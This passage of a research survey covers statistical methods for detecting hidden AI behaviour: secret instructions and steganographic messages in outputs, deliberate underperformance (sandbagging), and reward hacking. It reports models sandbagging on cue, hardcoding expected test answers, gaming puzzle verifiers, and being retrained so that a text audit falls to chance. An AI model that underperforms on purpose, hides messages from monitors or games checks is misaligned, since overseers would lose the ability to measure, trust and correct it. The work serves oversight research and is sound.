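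The table gives the results as AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random output (or batch of outputs) from one source above one from the other, so 0.5 is chance. For comparison, Amram showed the hidden instructions to GPT-4.1 and to the model that had written the outputs, and asked each which instruction was responsible. The last column gives the higher of their two results.

| Hidden instructions compared | Type of output | Base model, 1 output | Base model, 30 outputs | Models asked directly, 30 outputs |
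|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains | Numbers | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles | Numbers | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Owls or none | Numbers | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm or none | Answers | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Answers | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

In the comparison between secret harm and no instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that wrote the answers scored 0.36. Scores far below 0.5 still contain information, but a tester without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse them.

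The improvement from one output to thirty is about what we would expect if each output gave independent evidence. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.62 for one output implies about 0.95 for thirty. Under the same assumption, a test at the 5% level would have about 11% power at an AUC of 0.62 and about 70% at 0.94.

Several controls support the result. When Amram adjusted for answer length, the AUCs for thirty outputs changed by at most 0.05. Descriptions of animal lovers barely separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones, so the signal was fairly specific to the right description. A Qwen base model, from a different family, still achieved an AUC of 0.82 on Olmo's secretly harmful answers. Given ten answers and six possible instructions, the Olmo base model identified the right instruction 50% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

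The method also clearly failed in some cases. On number sequences, the base model did not separate secret harm from secret friendship (AUC 0.52). When Amram told the owl and eagle models not to mention their animals, the AUC for their written answers fell to 0.56. A vague description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" separated secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones very well (0.95), but it separated the owl lover's answers even better (1.00), although the owl lover had no secret. The description seems mostly to have detected that the model had received some special instruction.

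The scores also overstate the evidence. Amram found that a log-ratio typically needs to be multiplied by about 0.3 to reflect the actual strength of the evidence. A total of 10 nats would imply odds of 22,000 to 1 without this correction, but closer to 20 to 1 with it. Amram could largely fix the problem by prompting the audited model with each instruction and calibrating on its answers. Calibrating on a different model or a different pair of instructions did not work.

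A tester can avoid the problem by using the total only as a test statistic. They would ask the same model the same thirty questions 99 times without the suspected instruction, then rank the suspect batch's total among the 99 others. The p-value from this rank is valid even if the total is badly calibrated, as long as the tester chose the descriptions beforehand. Amram reports AUCs but did not run this test.

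The experiment is also easier than many real audits. Its hidden aims came from instructions, whereas a real model's aims may come from training. The tester's list of explanations also included the right one. Amram cites a 2026 study in which researchers trained a narrow secret loyalty into a model, and audits without access to the model's internals largely failed to find it.

### The limit on testing the text alone

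Without a key or a good guess, a tester can try many scores, but the total variation distance between selected and ordinary outputs limits them all. A test is a rule that flags some set of outputs. Its false-positive rate, α, is the probability of that set under the reference distribution, and its power is the probability of the same set under selection. If the distance between the two distributions is δ, these probabilities differ by at most δ for any set. Therefore

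power ≤ α + δ.

If the distance δ is 0.02, a test at the 5% level can have at most 7% power. More outputs can help, because the distance between batches of n independent outputs can be as large as nδ. With 100 outputs and δ = 0.001, power is at most 15%. Random alterations can't increase the distance, so the limit also applies to every local outlier test.

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) dates Christian Cachin's information-theoretic definition of steganographic security to 1998. The definition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of ordinary outputs and outputs with hidden messages. A scheme is perfectly secure if this divergence is zero. The two distributions are then identical, so δ = 0 and no test of the text alone can have more power than its false-positive rate, which is no better than flagging outputs at random.

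This seems paradoxical, because the sender really does select the output. Suppose a secret rule divides ordinary outputs into sixteen groups with equal total probability, and each group stands for one message. If encryption makes all sixteen messages equally likely, the sender uses each group one time in sixteen. A text with ordinary probability p(x) then appears with probability

1/16 × p(x)/(1/16) = p(x).

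A company that always selects answers favouring its product shifts the distribution of answers in one direction, but someone sending encrypted messages shifts it in a different direction each time, so the shifts cancel out.

In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn introduced a weaker requirement than perfect security. Their definition allows the distributions to differ as long as no tester with realistic computing power can tell them apart. Rinberg and colleagues note that this kind of steganography is possible if basic cryptography is possible.

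Perfect security is also possible with language models. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. The scheme sometimes corrupts the message and needs too much computation to be practical with a large vocabulary.

A model that hides information without such a scheme will probably shift its output distribution. The models in Amram's experiment did, and they were not instructed to match the statistics of ordinary text. Current models are also much worse at some kinds of concealment than others. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) compared hiding a known piece of information in a text with working through a problem inside a text that looks innocent. Models learned to hide information more easily across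 three ways of inducing the behaviour. According to the paper, there was no known earlier demonstration of hidden reasoning in its full sense.

### Does the text help one reader more than another?

The limit applies only to tests that examine only the text. A hidden message normally has a purpose, so the tester can also examine what the text enables a reader to do. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it may be both sender and receiver. If the reasoning contains a code that depends on the exact wording, paraphrasing it should make it less useful to the model.

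Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tried this on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger collected 10,000 of the model's correct solutions to math problems, including the reasoning, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of the Claude 3.7 base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The two copies scored almost equally well on a standard set of math problems. Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks gave slightly worse results.

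In a later comment, Roger roughly estimated how much hidden reasoning the experiment could have missed. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any hidden code, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. The one-fifth figure was a judgement based on reading the paraphrases, so the estimate is not a proven bound.

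Anwar and colleagues argue that both outcomes of such an experiment are hard to interpret. Some codes survive paraphrasing, and the newly trained model may fail to learn a code that the original model used. In either case, the two copies would perform equally well despite the hidden reasoning. A paraphraser can also drop legitimate steps, which makes the paraphrased version less useful even if there is no code.

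Ranking the original's usefulness among 99 paraphrases would not give a valid p-value either, because paraphrasing is usually not reversible and every paraphrase may have lost something.

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers of the same text. The receiver is the model that may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Their measure, called the steganographic gap, is

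(receiver's accuracy with the text − without it) − (sentinel's accuracy with the text − without it).

In one experiment, a model learned to use private codewords while tracking a series of coin flips. Reading its own reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model without the codewords gained only about 8% as much. In another experiment, a model used a positive or negative tone to signal whether to approve a loan. The sentinel could read this signal at least as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap.

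The comparison can work even against perfectly secure steganography, because it doesn't depend on how the text looks. But it requires a task on which the hidden information would help. A receiver can shrink the gap by deliberately performing badly on that task, or by waiting until after the test to use the information. A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can create a gap even when there is no code, so Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different abilities. The gap is an estimate of an effect, so a tester would still need comparison data to turn it into a p-value.

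Both methods fail if the hidden computation never passes through the text. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose loan decisions followed a hidden rule, while its written reasoning played no part in applying it.

### Can the same random seed reproduce the output?

A tester can also check whether the model's own random choices produced the released text. Rinberg and colleagues studied this as a defence against an attacker who has taken over a company's servers and is smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary answers.

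In this design, a secure log records every prompt, output and random seed. A separate, trusted computer checks a random sample of the outputs with the same model and seeds. A single pass through each output gives the model's probabilities for every next token, and the seed then determines which token the model should have chosen at each position, so the computer doesn't need to generate the output again.

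The seed makes such a difference because it removes almost all the freedom that a sender could exploit. Thousands of answers may be equally plausible without the seed, but it narrows them to almost exactly one that an honest server could have produced. In the example with sixteen groups, that answer falls in the right group only one time in sixteen. A sender who can't choose the seed must release a different answer the other 94% of the time, and only someone with the seed can detect this.

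The match is not perfect even on an honest server. Rinberg and colleagues found that small numerical differences between runs left about 2% of tokens undetermined. If each of those tokens had two acceptable values, an attacker could hide about 10 bits in a 500-token answer. This calculation is simplified, and the authors warn that an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens undetermined.

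An experiment with 500 prompts and four open-weight models also measured how much information an attacker could hide without being caught. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced this to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send, with a false-positive rate below 1%. A theft that would have taken one day without the check would therefore take more than 200.

The company can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If an attacker alters 1% of answers and the company checks 500 at random, it has a 99.3% chance of checking at least one altered answer. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the company will check, and the log and the checking computer must be secure. As with the *DiFR* check, the seed must be fixed in advance.

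The check covers only interference with the sampling process. If training or a logged prompt leads the model to hide a message, rerunning the model with the same seed will reproduce that message, and the output will pass the check.

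## Testing for deliberate underperformance

A single wrong answer from a language model looks the same whether the model didn't know the answer, made a slip, or knew the answer and withheld it. Under pass/fail scoring, it also gets the same score as some of the model's fresh attempts, or as all of them if the model withholds the answer every time.

The evidence therefore has to come from patterns across many questions, and the tester needs something to compare the model's ordinary answers with. Researchers have compared suspected sandbaggers with blind guessers, honest weaker models, the same model under a different prompt, and copies of the model with perturbed weights.

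### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists who suspect a patient of feigning an impairment sometimes give a forced-choice test, in which the patient must pick an answer to every question. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets 25 right on average and has a probability of about 0.001 of getting 12 or fewer. A score of 12 therefore suggests that the patient recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

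With a language model, the tester can make this p-value exact by shuffling the options so that each right answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. A model that ignores the content of the options then has a one-in-four chance of answering each question correctly, even if it always answers B. The test needs no reference model because the randomness comes from the tester's shuffle, as it comes from the new keys in a watermark test.

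A score well below chance shows that the model's answers depend on the content of the options, but it doesn't prove intent. An honest model that has learned a common misconception will also score below chance on questions about it.

The bigger problem is that a sandbagger can easily pass. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, deliberately misses a share m of those, and guesses the rest. With four options, its expected score is

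k(1 − m) + (1 − k)/4.

On a test with four options per question, a model's expected score falls below chance only if it deliberately misses more than 3/4 of the answers it knows, however many it knows. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers, misses all of them on purpose and guesses on the rest will get about 5 right, and a test for below-chance scores will almost certainly catch it. If it misses only half of the answers it knows, it will get about 45 right and look like a mediocre honest model. With ten options per question, it has to miss more than 90% of the answers it knows before its expected score falls below chance.

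In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who feign impairment. Cacioli looked for such scores in three small open-weight models, telling each to underperform deliberately on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the twelve scores fell below the chance rate of 10%, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. Yet both were able to avoid right answers, since they scored well below chance in most subjects, and as low as 2.4%, when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer.

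The third model, Llama-3-8B, underperformed by answering E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions whose right answer was E, it scored 33 percentage points higher when underperforming than when trying to answer correctly.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the answer options of 2,000 questions to check whether Llama was following the letters or the content. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. After the rotation, it got 72% of questions right when the answer was E and 4% when the answer was A. Its total score before the rotation was 21.7%, more than twice the chance rate, so a below-chance test would have missed the sandbagging, but the uneven spread of letters would have revealed it. However, only one of the three models behaved this way, and nobody knows how often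 other unusual prompts produce the same pattern in an honest model. A more capable sandbagger might also choose plausible wrong answers and leave the letters evenly spread.

### Which questions the model misses

A model that deliberately underperforms by withholding correct answers at random will miss many easy questions, whereas an honest weak model mostly misses hard ones. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a strong model can answer 48 of the easy ones and 32 of the hard ones. If it randomly withholds enough answers to score 50, it will get about 30 easy and 20 hard questions right. An honest model with the same score might get 44 easy and 6 hard questions right.

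To turn this difference into a p-value, the tester could collect honest models with similar total scores, count how many easy questions each one missed, and apply the rank formula. The p-value is valid if the suspect model would be exchangeable with the others if it were honest. With 19 honest models, the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

Exchangeability is hard to justify because honest models have different strengths. Taylor and colleagues included tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent in the UK AI Security Institute's contest because Llama-3.1-8B, the weak model used as a trusted reference, won or drew 97% of its games. Larger honest models did worse, which could make them look like sandbaggers.

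The comparison also fails when the model misses nearly everything. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail math word problems whenever the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. One of them, based on Qwen 2.5-3B, got 50.5% right without the marker and 2% with it. A detector compared its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions with the pattern expected of a weaker model. The model's suspicion score was 0, and the threshold for flagging was 0.5, because accuracy was close to zero at every level of difficulty and so showed no pattern. A test for below-chance accuracy wouldn't have helped either, because the questions weren't multiple choice.

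A sandbagger can also copy the errors of a real weaker model. Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers in the institute's contest, was a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to reproduce the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password. It therefore tends to make mistakes where a genuinely weak model would. The limit on tests for hidden messages applies here too, but δ is now the distance between the sandbagger's answers and the weaker model's. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero and no analysis of the answers can tell the two models apart.

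### Changing the prompt

A model that sandbags only during evaluations must recognise them from something in its input. The tester can therefore ask the same questions in two forms, one that reads like an exam and one that reads like a casual message from a user, and compare the results question by question.

Suppose the model gets 30 out of 200 questions right only in the casual form and 12 right only in the formal form. If the wording made no difference, the correct answer to each of these 42 questions would be equally likely to come from either form. The probability of 30 or more coming from the casual form would then be about 0.004.

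This p-value is evidence that the wording matters, but wording can matter for reasons other than sandbagging. Rewriting a question can make it easier or leave out a detail. A formal question about a dangerous subject may prompt more refusals, and a grader may mark short casual answers more generously. The tester can estimate these effects by giving the same pairs of questions to honest models, or by testing the suspected model on harmless subjects, and then check whether the suspected model's gap between wordings is unusually large.

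A real gap may also come from the company rather than the model's own behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the June 2026 system card (a developer's published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to the card, a classifier would detect attempts to use the model to develop frontier language models, and the system would then silently degrade the model's performance.

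Another design keeps the question the same and changes the stated consequences of answering correctly. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the prompt pairs a harmless data-analysis question with a claim that success on such questions indicates an ability to falsify research. It adds that the model has already answered ten questions correctly, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will undergo training to remove the capability. The experiment measures the model's general propensity to sandbag, not whether it sandbagged on any particular evaluation.

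The experiment uses only questions that the model got right without the threat. Some of those answers may have been lucky. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, it will get only about 70% of the selected questions right on a second attempt, even without the threat. Testers should therefore compare the model's score under the threat with its score on a second attempt without it. Comparing with the first attempt would make an honest model appear to lose about 30 points.

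Changing the prompt won't reveal deliberate underperformance if the tester doesn't change the feature that the model responds to. Soopal and colleagues trained eight more models to fail math problems when the audit marker was present. Under a short system prompt, adding the marker changed their accuracy by between −10 and +4.5 percentage points. Under a longer prompt that also asked for step-by-step working and a fixed answer format, the same marker lowered accuracy by 40 to 84.5 points. A tester who used only the short prompt would have concluded that the marker was harmless.

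The builders in the institute's contest gave their other sandbagger, Oak, an even less obvious trigger. It underperformed on hacking challenges when the prompt listed its software tools with the usual four-space indentation, and performed normally when the indentation was two spaces.

*Same Question, Different Lies* describes cross-context consistency, a method that doesn't require finding the trigger. The tester asks each question in several paraphrased forms and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Someone who doesn't understand a topic tends to be confused about the same things each time, but someone who is pretending has to decide each time how to appear weak, and these decisions may not match. For example, if a model can answer a question but withholds the correct answer half the time, choosing independently for each version, it will answer at least one of four versions correctly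 15 times out of 16.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that the method caught 67% of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. They also tested detectors trained to recognise deceptive text. These caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and sandbagging answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to tell the models apart. Using a trusted second model for the reference distribution carries the same risk, since the test could pick up differences between the models instead of sandbagging.

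A model that always fails on the same topics, or consistently imitates a weaker model, should be harder to catch with consistency checks. Soopal and colleagues call cross-context consistency the strongest current detector that needs only a model's outputs, but they did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues added random numbers from a normal distribution to a model's weights, increased the size of this noise in stages, and measured accuracy at each stage. Accuracy usually falls steadily in a model that isn't sandbagging, but it may rise at first in one that is, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the model's ability.

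The experiments covered models of several architectures and sizes, and three ways of producing sandbagging. Some models were prompted to underperform, others were fine-tuned to do so, and one underperformed in a scenario that gave it a reason but no instruction. An early version, *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment*, used multiple-choice questions from MMLU (academic subjects), AI2 (science) and WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction). The researchers also built a classifier using the effect of noise on accuracy.

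The uninstructed case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Noise raised its accuracy on 30 problems from 66.6% to 100%, so ten problems went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all ten would be improvements is 1 in 1,024. A tester who tried ten noise levels and reported the best would have to multiply this probability by ten, which gives about 0.01.

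However, the effect isn't reliable. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, on a sample of math problems, but only some random draws of the noise improved the sandbagging model's score.

Adding noise improved accuracy much less in models built to escape detection than in models merely told to sandbag. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tested two models built to escape detection, Cedar and Oak, with a variant of the method. They divided each model's highest accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. This improvement ratio was typically about 2 for models merely told to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the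 ratios varied widely.

If these spreads are the standard deviations of two normal distributions, a randomly chosen sandbagged task will have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen honest one only about 66% of the time. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect about 28% of the sandbagged tasks.

### What carries over from the theorems

Like a local outlier test, noise injection makes many small random changes to one object and checks where the original ranks. But it changes the model instead of the model's output, so the basis for the √(2ε) bound no longer applies.

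The bound requires innocent originals to be random draws from a distribution that the changes leave unaltered. Repeatedly adding normal noise to weights has no such distribution, because the weights drift ever further from their starting point. A tester could fix this by shrinking the weights slightly before each addition, which keeps the random walk within a stable range. Even then, no honest model would be a typical draw from the resulting distribution, because training openly selects weights for performance through a very large number of small adjustments.

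If the test score were accuracy, an honest model would outscore almost all of its noisy copies, and the Pennsylvania test would flag it. That finding of selection would be correct but useless, because a tester who suspects sandbagging wants to know whether the original scores unusually low for a trained model. The appropriate null hypothesis is therefore that the model is near a local peak, where small changes rarely improve accuracy.

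The tester can use ordinary statistics to test this null hypothesis, but the improvement ratio is biased upward because the highest of several results is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of ten noise levels, and the tester measures it with 100 fresh questions at each level. Each result has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of the ten will average about 58%, giving a ratio of about 1.15 without any real improvement. To avoid this bias, the tester can use half the questions to choose the most promising noisy copy, then compare that copy with the original, question by question, on the other half. The resulting p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that the chosen copy is no more accurate than the original.

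Rejecting that claim doesn't prove sandbagging. Training improves a model's performance on the training objective, which may differ from the evaluation, so an honest model may answer in the wrong format or give up too early. Noise may correct such habits by chance. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise could not distinguish sandbagging from this innocent underperformance.

The rank formula can provide a proven false-positive rate if the tester has enough honest models for comparison. The tester would apply the same noise procedure to, say, 19 honest models and rank the suspect model's improvement ratio among theirs. This extends the method of calibrating on clean outputs to whole models, and it assumes that the suspect, if honest, is exchangeable with the others. Few testers have 19 suitable models, so in practice the support for noise injection comes from experiments rather than a proven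 false-positive rate.

### Sandbaggers built to escape detection

The institute's contest is the most demanding published test of these methods, because the builders trained their models to mislead the auditors. They gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. They also chose difficult tasks, on which mistakes look more natural. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes earlier work at the institute in which a model that read other models' reasoning got worse at spotting sandbagging as the tasks got harder.

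| Method | What the auditors need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, but false suspicion of honest models |
| Changing the system prompt | Control of the prompt | Some honest models improved more than Cedar |
| Deception probes | The model's internal activity | High readings for Cedar, none of use for Oak, and false alarms from double negatives |
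| Adding noise (after the contest) | The weights | Slightly larger average improvement on sandbagged tasks |
| Training on one correct example | Ability to train the model | Full recovery of both sandbaggers, but also gains of about 10 points in some honest models |

The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They were most confident that Cedar was safe, but it was one of the two sandbaggers. They also became suspicious of an honest model called Yew, which was the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so they interpreted Yew's failures as deliberate.

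In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They took one correct solution to a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured how much its score rose. This identified Cedar and cleared one honest model, but the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. They had no time to try the method on the hacking challenges. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score there by 35 points. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was probably ordinary learning.

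Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove sandbagging, even if training can't reliably detect it. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score rose after training.

The training examples have to match the conditions under which the model sandbags. Cedar and Oak underperformed by default, so ordinary examples worked. Soopal and colleagues' model underperformed only when it saw the audit marker. After training on 50 correct solutions without the marker, its accuracy with the marker was 1%, compared with 4% before. In a small earlier run with a different model, adding the marker to the examples raised accuracy from 4% to 24%.

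Good examples may also be scarce for tasks that humans find difficult. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports an experiment in which training recovered 88% of a sandbagging model's true ability on math questions, but only 36% when the supervisor was very weak. In some runs, further training with reinforcement learning partly undid the improvement because the model learned to answer correctly during training but kept sandbagging in deployment.

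Soopal and colleagues also measured how quickly an attacker can defeat a fixed detector. Their text audit compared a model's answers with and without the marker, using features such as length and hedging phrases. At first it had an AUC of 0.978, almost entirely because "I think" appeared in 53 of 60 sandbagged answers and in none of the others. When they removed the phrase from the training data and retrained the model, the AUC fell to 0.659. After they shortened the other inserted phrases and retrained again, it fell to 0.560, close to chance, while the marker still cut accuracy from 42.5% to 2.5%. Such a training run took less than four minutes. Probes of internal activity didn't solve the problem, because they flagged 99% of examples from models that had received similar but harmless training.

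Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models, including Cedar and Oak, eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confessed on three of them, and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on six.

Developers' published checks for sandbagging have relied partly on reading transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that Anthropic had a model review 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of sandbagging or refusal. *Sandbagging*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar review of 1,000 transcripts, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each one from 0 to 10. Such a review can catch a model that makes obviously deliberate mistakes or mentions its plan in its reasoning. Cedar did neither, and the auditors found nothing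 suspicious in its transcripts.

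## Testing for reward hacking

A correct program scores higher than almost all of its altered versions, because changing a few characters at random usually makes it crash or give wrong answers. Shuffling the sentences of a careful essay rarely improves it either. An outlier test that uses the reward as its test score will therefore flag honest work. The flag is accurate in a sense, because a correct program was selected for passing tests, but the user asked for that selection.

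Comparing the output with fresh attempts by the same model can still flag honest solutions and miss cheating. Suppose a model honestly solves a hard task once in 200 attempts. When it succeeds, there is a 61% chance that none of 99 fresh attempts will also succeed, in which case p = 0.01 and the test flags the honest solution. If another model cheats successfully on every attempt, all 99 fresh attempts will tie with the original, so p = 1 and the test misses the cheating.

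*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same difficulty with reward models, the AI models that score answers during training. Genuine and exploitative answers can both score highly, so its detector uses the reward model's internal activity instead of the reward alone. A tester who can't see that activity needs a second measure of the output's quality.

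### Comparing the reward with real quality

The tester can make changes that shouldn't affect quality, such as renaming a program's variables or removing compliments to the reader from an essay. They then score each version with both the original reward and a measure that played no part in producing the output. That measure could be a set of secret tests for a program or, for an essay, the judgement of experts who don't know which version is the original.

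| Reward after the change | Independent quality | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The reward doesn't depend on the changed feature, though it may depend on some other irrelevant feature |
| Falls | Holds | The reward depended on something irrelevant to quality, as we would expect from reward hacking |
| Holds | Falls | The change did damage that the evaluator can't detect, so the reward is open to exploitation |
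| Falls | Falls | The change wasn't neutral, and the reward correctly registered the damage |

Even when only the reward falls, the cause may be entirely a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose a judge model gives higher scores to Python code that uses names like totalPrice instead of the more usual total_price. Converting the names to the usual style will lower the reward of any program that used the other style, including one whose author simply prefers it.

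To show selection, the tester must show that the output benefits from the flaw more than ordinary outputs do. They can measure how much the changes reduce the output's reward and quality, put both reductions on a common scale, and subtract the fall in quality from the fall in reward. They can then score 99 comparable outputs known to be free of hidden selection in the same way and apply the rank formula. The tester must choose the changes and both measures in advance.

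A small p-value from this procedure doesn't show that anyone meant to exploit the flaw. Suppose the reward is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The output with the highest reward out of 16 will on average be 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and error. A tester who could isolate the error and test it at the 5% level would flag about 31% of such outputs, even though the selector only wanted the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats selection of outputs as one way reward hacking can arise, alongside training, and recommends keeping evidence of quality that is independent of the score.

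Such evidence is often hard to get for a single output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an artificial setting that provides it. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on flawed rewards while an exact checker also scored every output, so they could compare the reward with the true score at each step. With one of the flawed rewards, every run ended with a lower true score than training on the exact reward did.

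If the independent measure is an AI judge, it needs testing too. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes software that tests whether a judge's scores stay stable when an edit preserves the meaning and change when an edit alters it. If scores drop after harmless edits, reward hacking can go undetected, because quality will appear to fall along with the reward. Honest work can also be mistaken for reward hacking if the judge's scores don't drop after harmful edits.

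### An invented coding example

A company asks a model to write a program that calculates parking charges. The company supplies 40 visible tests, each with an arrival time, a departure time, an hourly rate and the correct charge. The model's program passes all 40.

The tester writes a twin for each test by changing the times and rates but keeping the logic. For example, if the original stay crosses midnight, so does the new one. A trusted program calculates the correct charges. The model's program doesn't change, so a large drop in its score on the twins suggests that the original score depended on the particular numbers in the visible tests.

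Suppose the program passes 39 of the 40 new tests and fails one because of a rounding error, which is an ordinary bug. Now suppose it passes only 3. The tester finds that the program contains a table of the expected answers to the 40 original tests and returns zero for anything else. It passes the 3 new tests because they involve stays short enough to be free, so zero is the correct answer.

The tester can turn these results into exact p-values by writing both tests in each pair in advance and tossing a coin to decide which one the model sees. If the choice had no effect on the program, whenever the program passes only one test in a pair, that test is equally likely to be the visible or the hidden one. When the program passes only 3 new tests, there are 37 such pairs, and it passes the visible test in all of them, so p = 2⁻³⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻¹². When it passes 39 new tests, there is only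 one such pair, and p = 0.5.

However, honest programming can also produce a small p-value. A programmer who runs the visible tests and fixes every failure may still leave some hidden ones. Five missed edge cases are enough for p = 1/32, or about 0.03. The p-value shows only that the visible tests influenced the program, so the size of the drop matters more. The tester could rank the drop among those for honest programs written under the same conditions.

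*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses the same idea. Some of its tasks rely on official test suites that anyone can download, so an agent could copy the expected outputs into its program. The benchmark therefore also grades submissions on modified tests. The modified tests for Ethereum blockchain software, for example, change the account balances and computation limits. The developers also tested their graders with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work.

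### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied a change that cannot break a genuine solution. In their puzzles, a model gets descriptions of several trains, along with which ones travel east, and has to find a general rule, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that only tests whether each train gets the right label will accept the list.

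Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, works as follows.

1. The model gives one answer to the original puzzle.
2. A program renames every train and car but leaves their colours and other attributes unchanged.
3. The checker applies the same answer to both versions. If it works on the original but fails on the renamed puzzle, it is a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group. The last column of the table, derived from their accuracy figures, shows what share of the answers that passed the ordinary check in this group were shortcuts.

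| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Share of accepted answers in the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 58% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0% |

Some of the shortcuts looked like real rules. GPT-5 once listed particular cars by name and wrote that a train goes east if it has any of them.

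Eight models trained without reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models with this training, but the training doesn't always cause it, since OLMo-3 was trained this way and produced no shortcuts. They had to presume which training methods OpenAI used for its models.

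A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the checker that renames objects. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards from the two checkers began to diverge after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 out of 10 points by step 500. In the copy trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

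A correct rule that mentions only attributes can't fail after renaming, so the test never flags one by mistake. This follows from logic, so the test needs no p-value. But the test can miss other shortcuts. A model could list the complete attributes of every eastbound train instead of its name, and that list would still pass the test after renaming. Many tasks also have nothing like a name that the tester can change without changing the right answer.

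### Hidden tests that are harder than the visible ones

Tests that the model hasn't seen are easier to apply to ordinary software, but a failure is harder to interpret. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. The *SpecBench* "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates.

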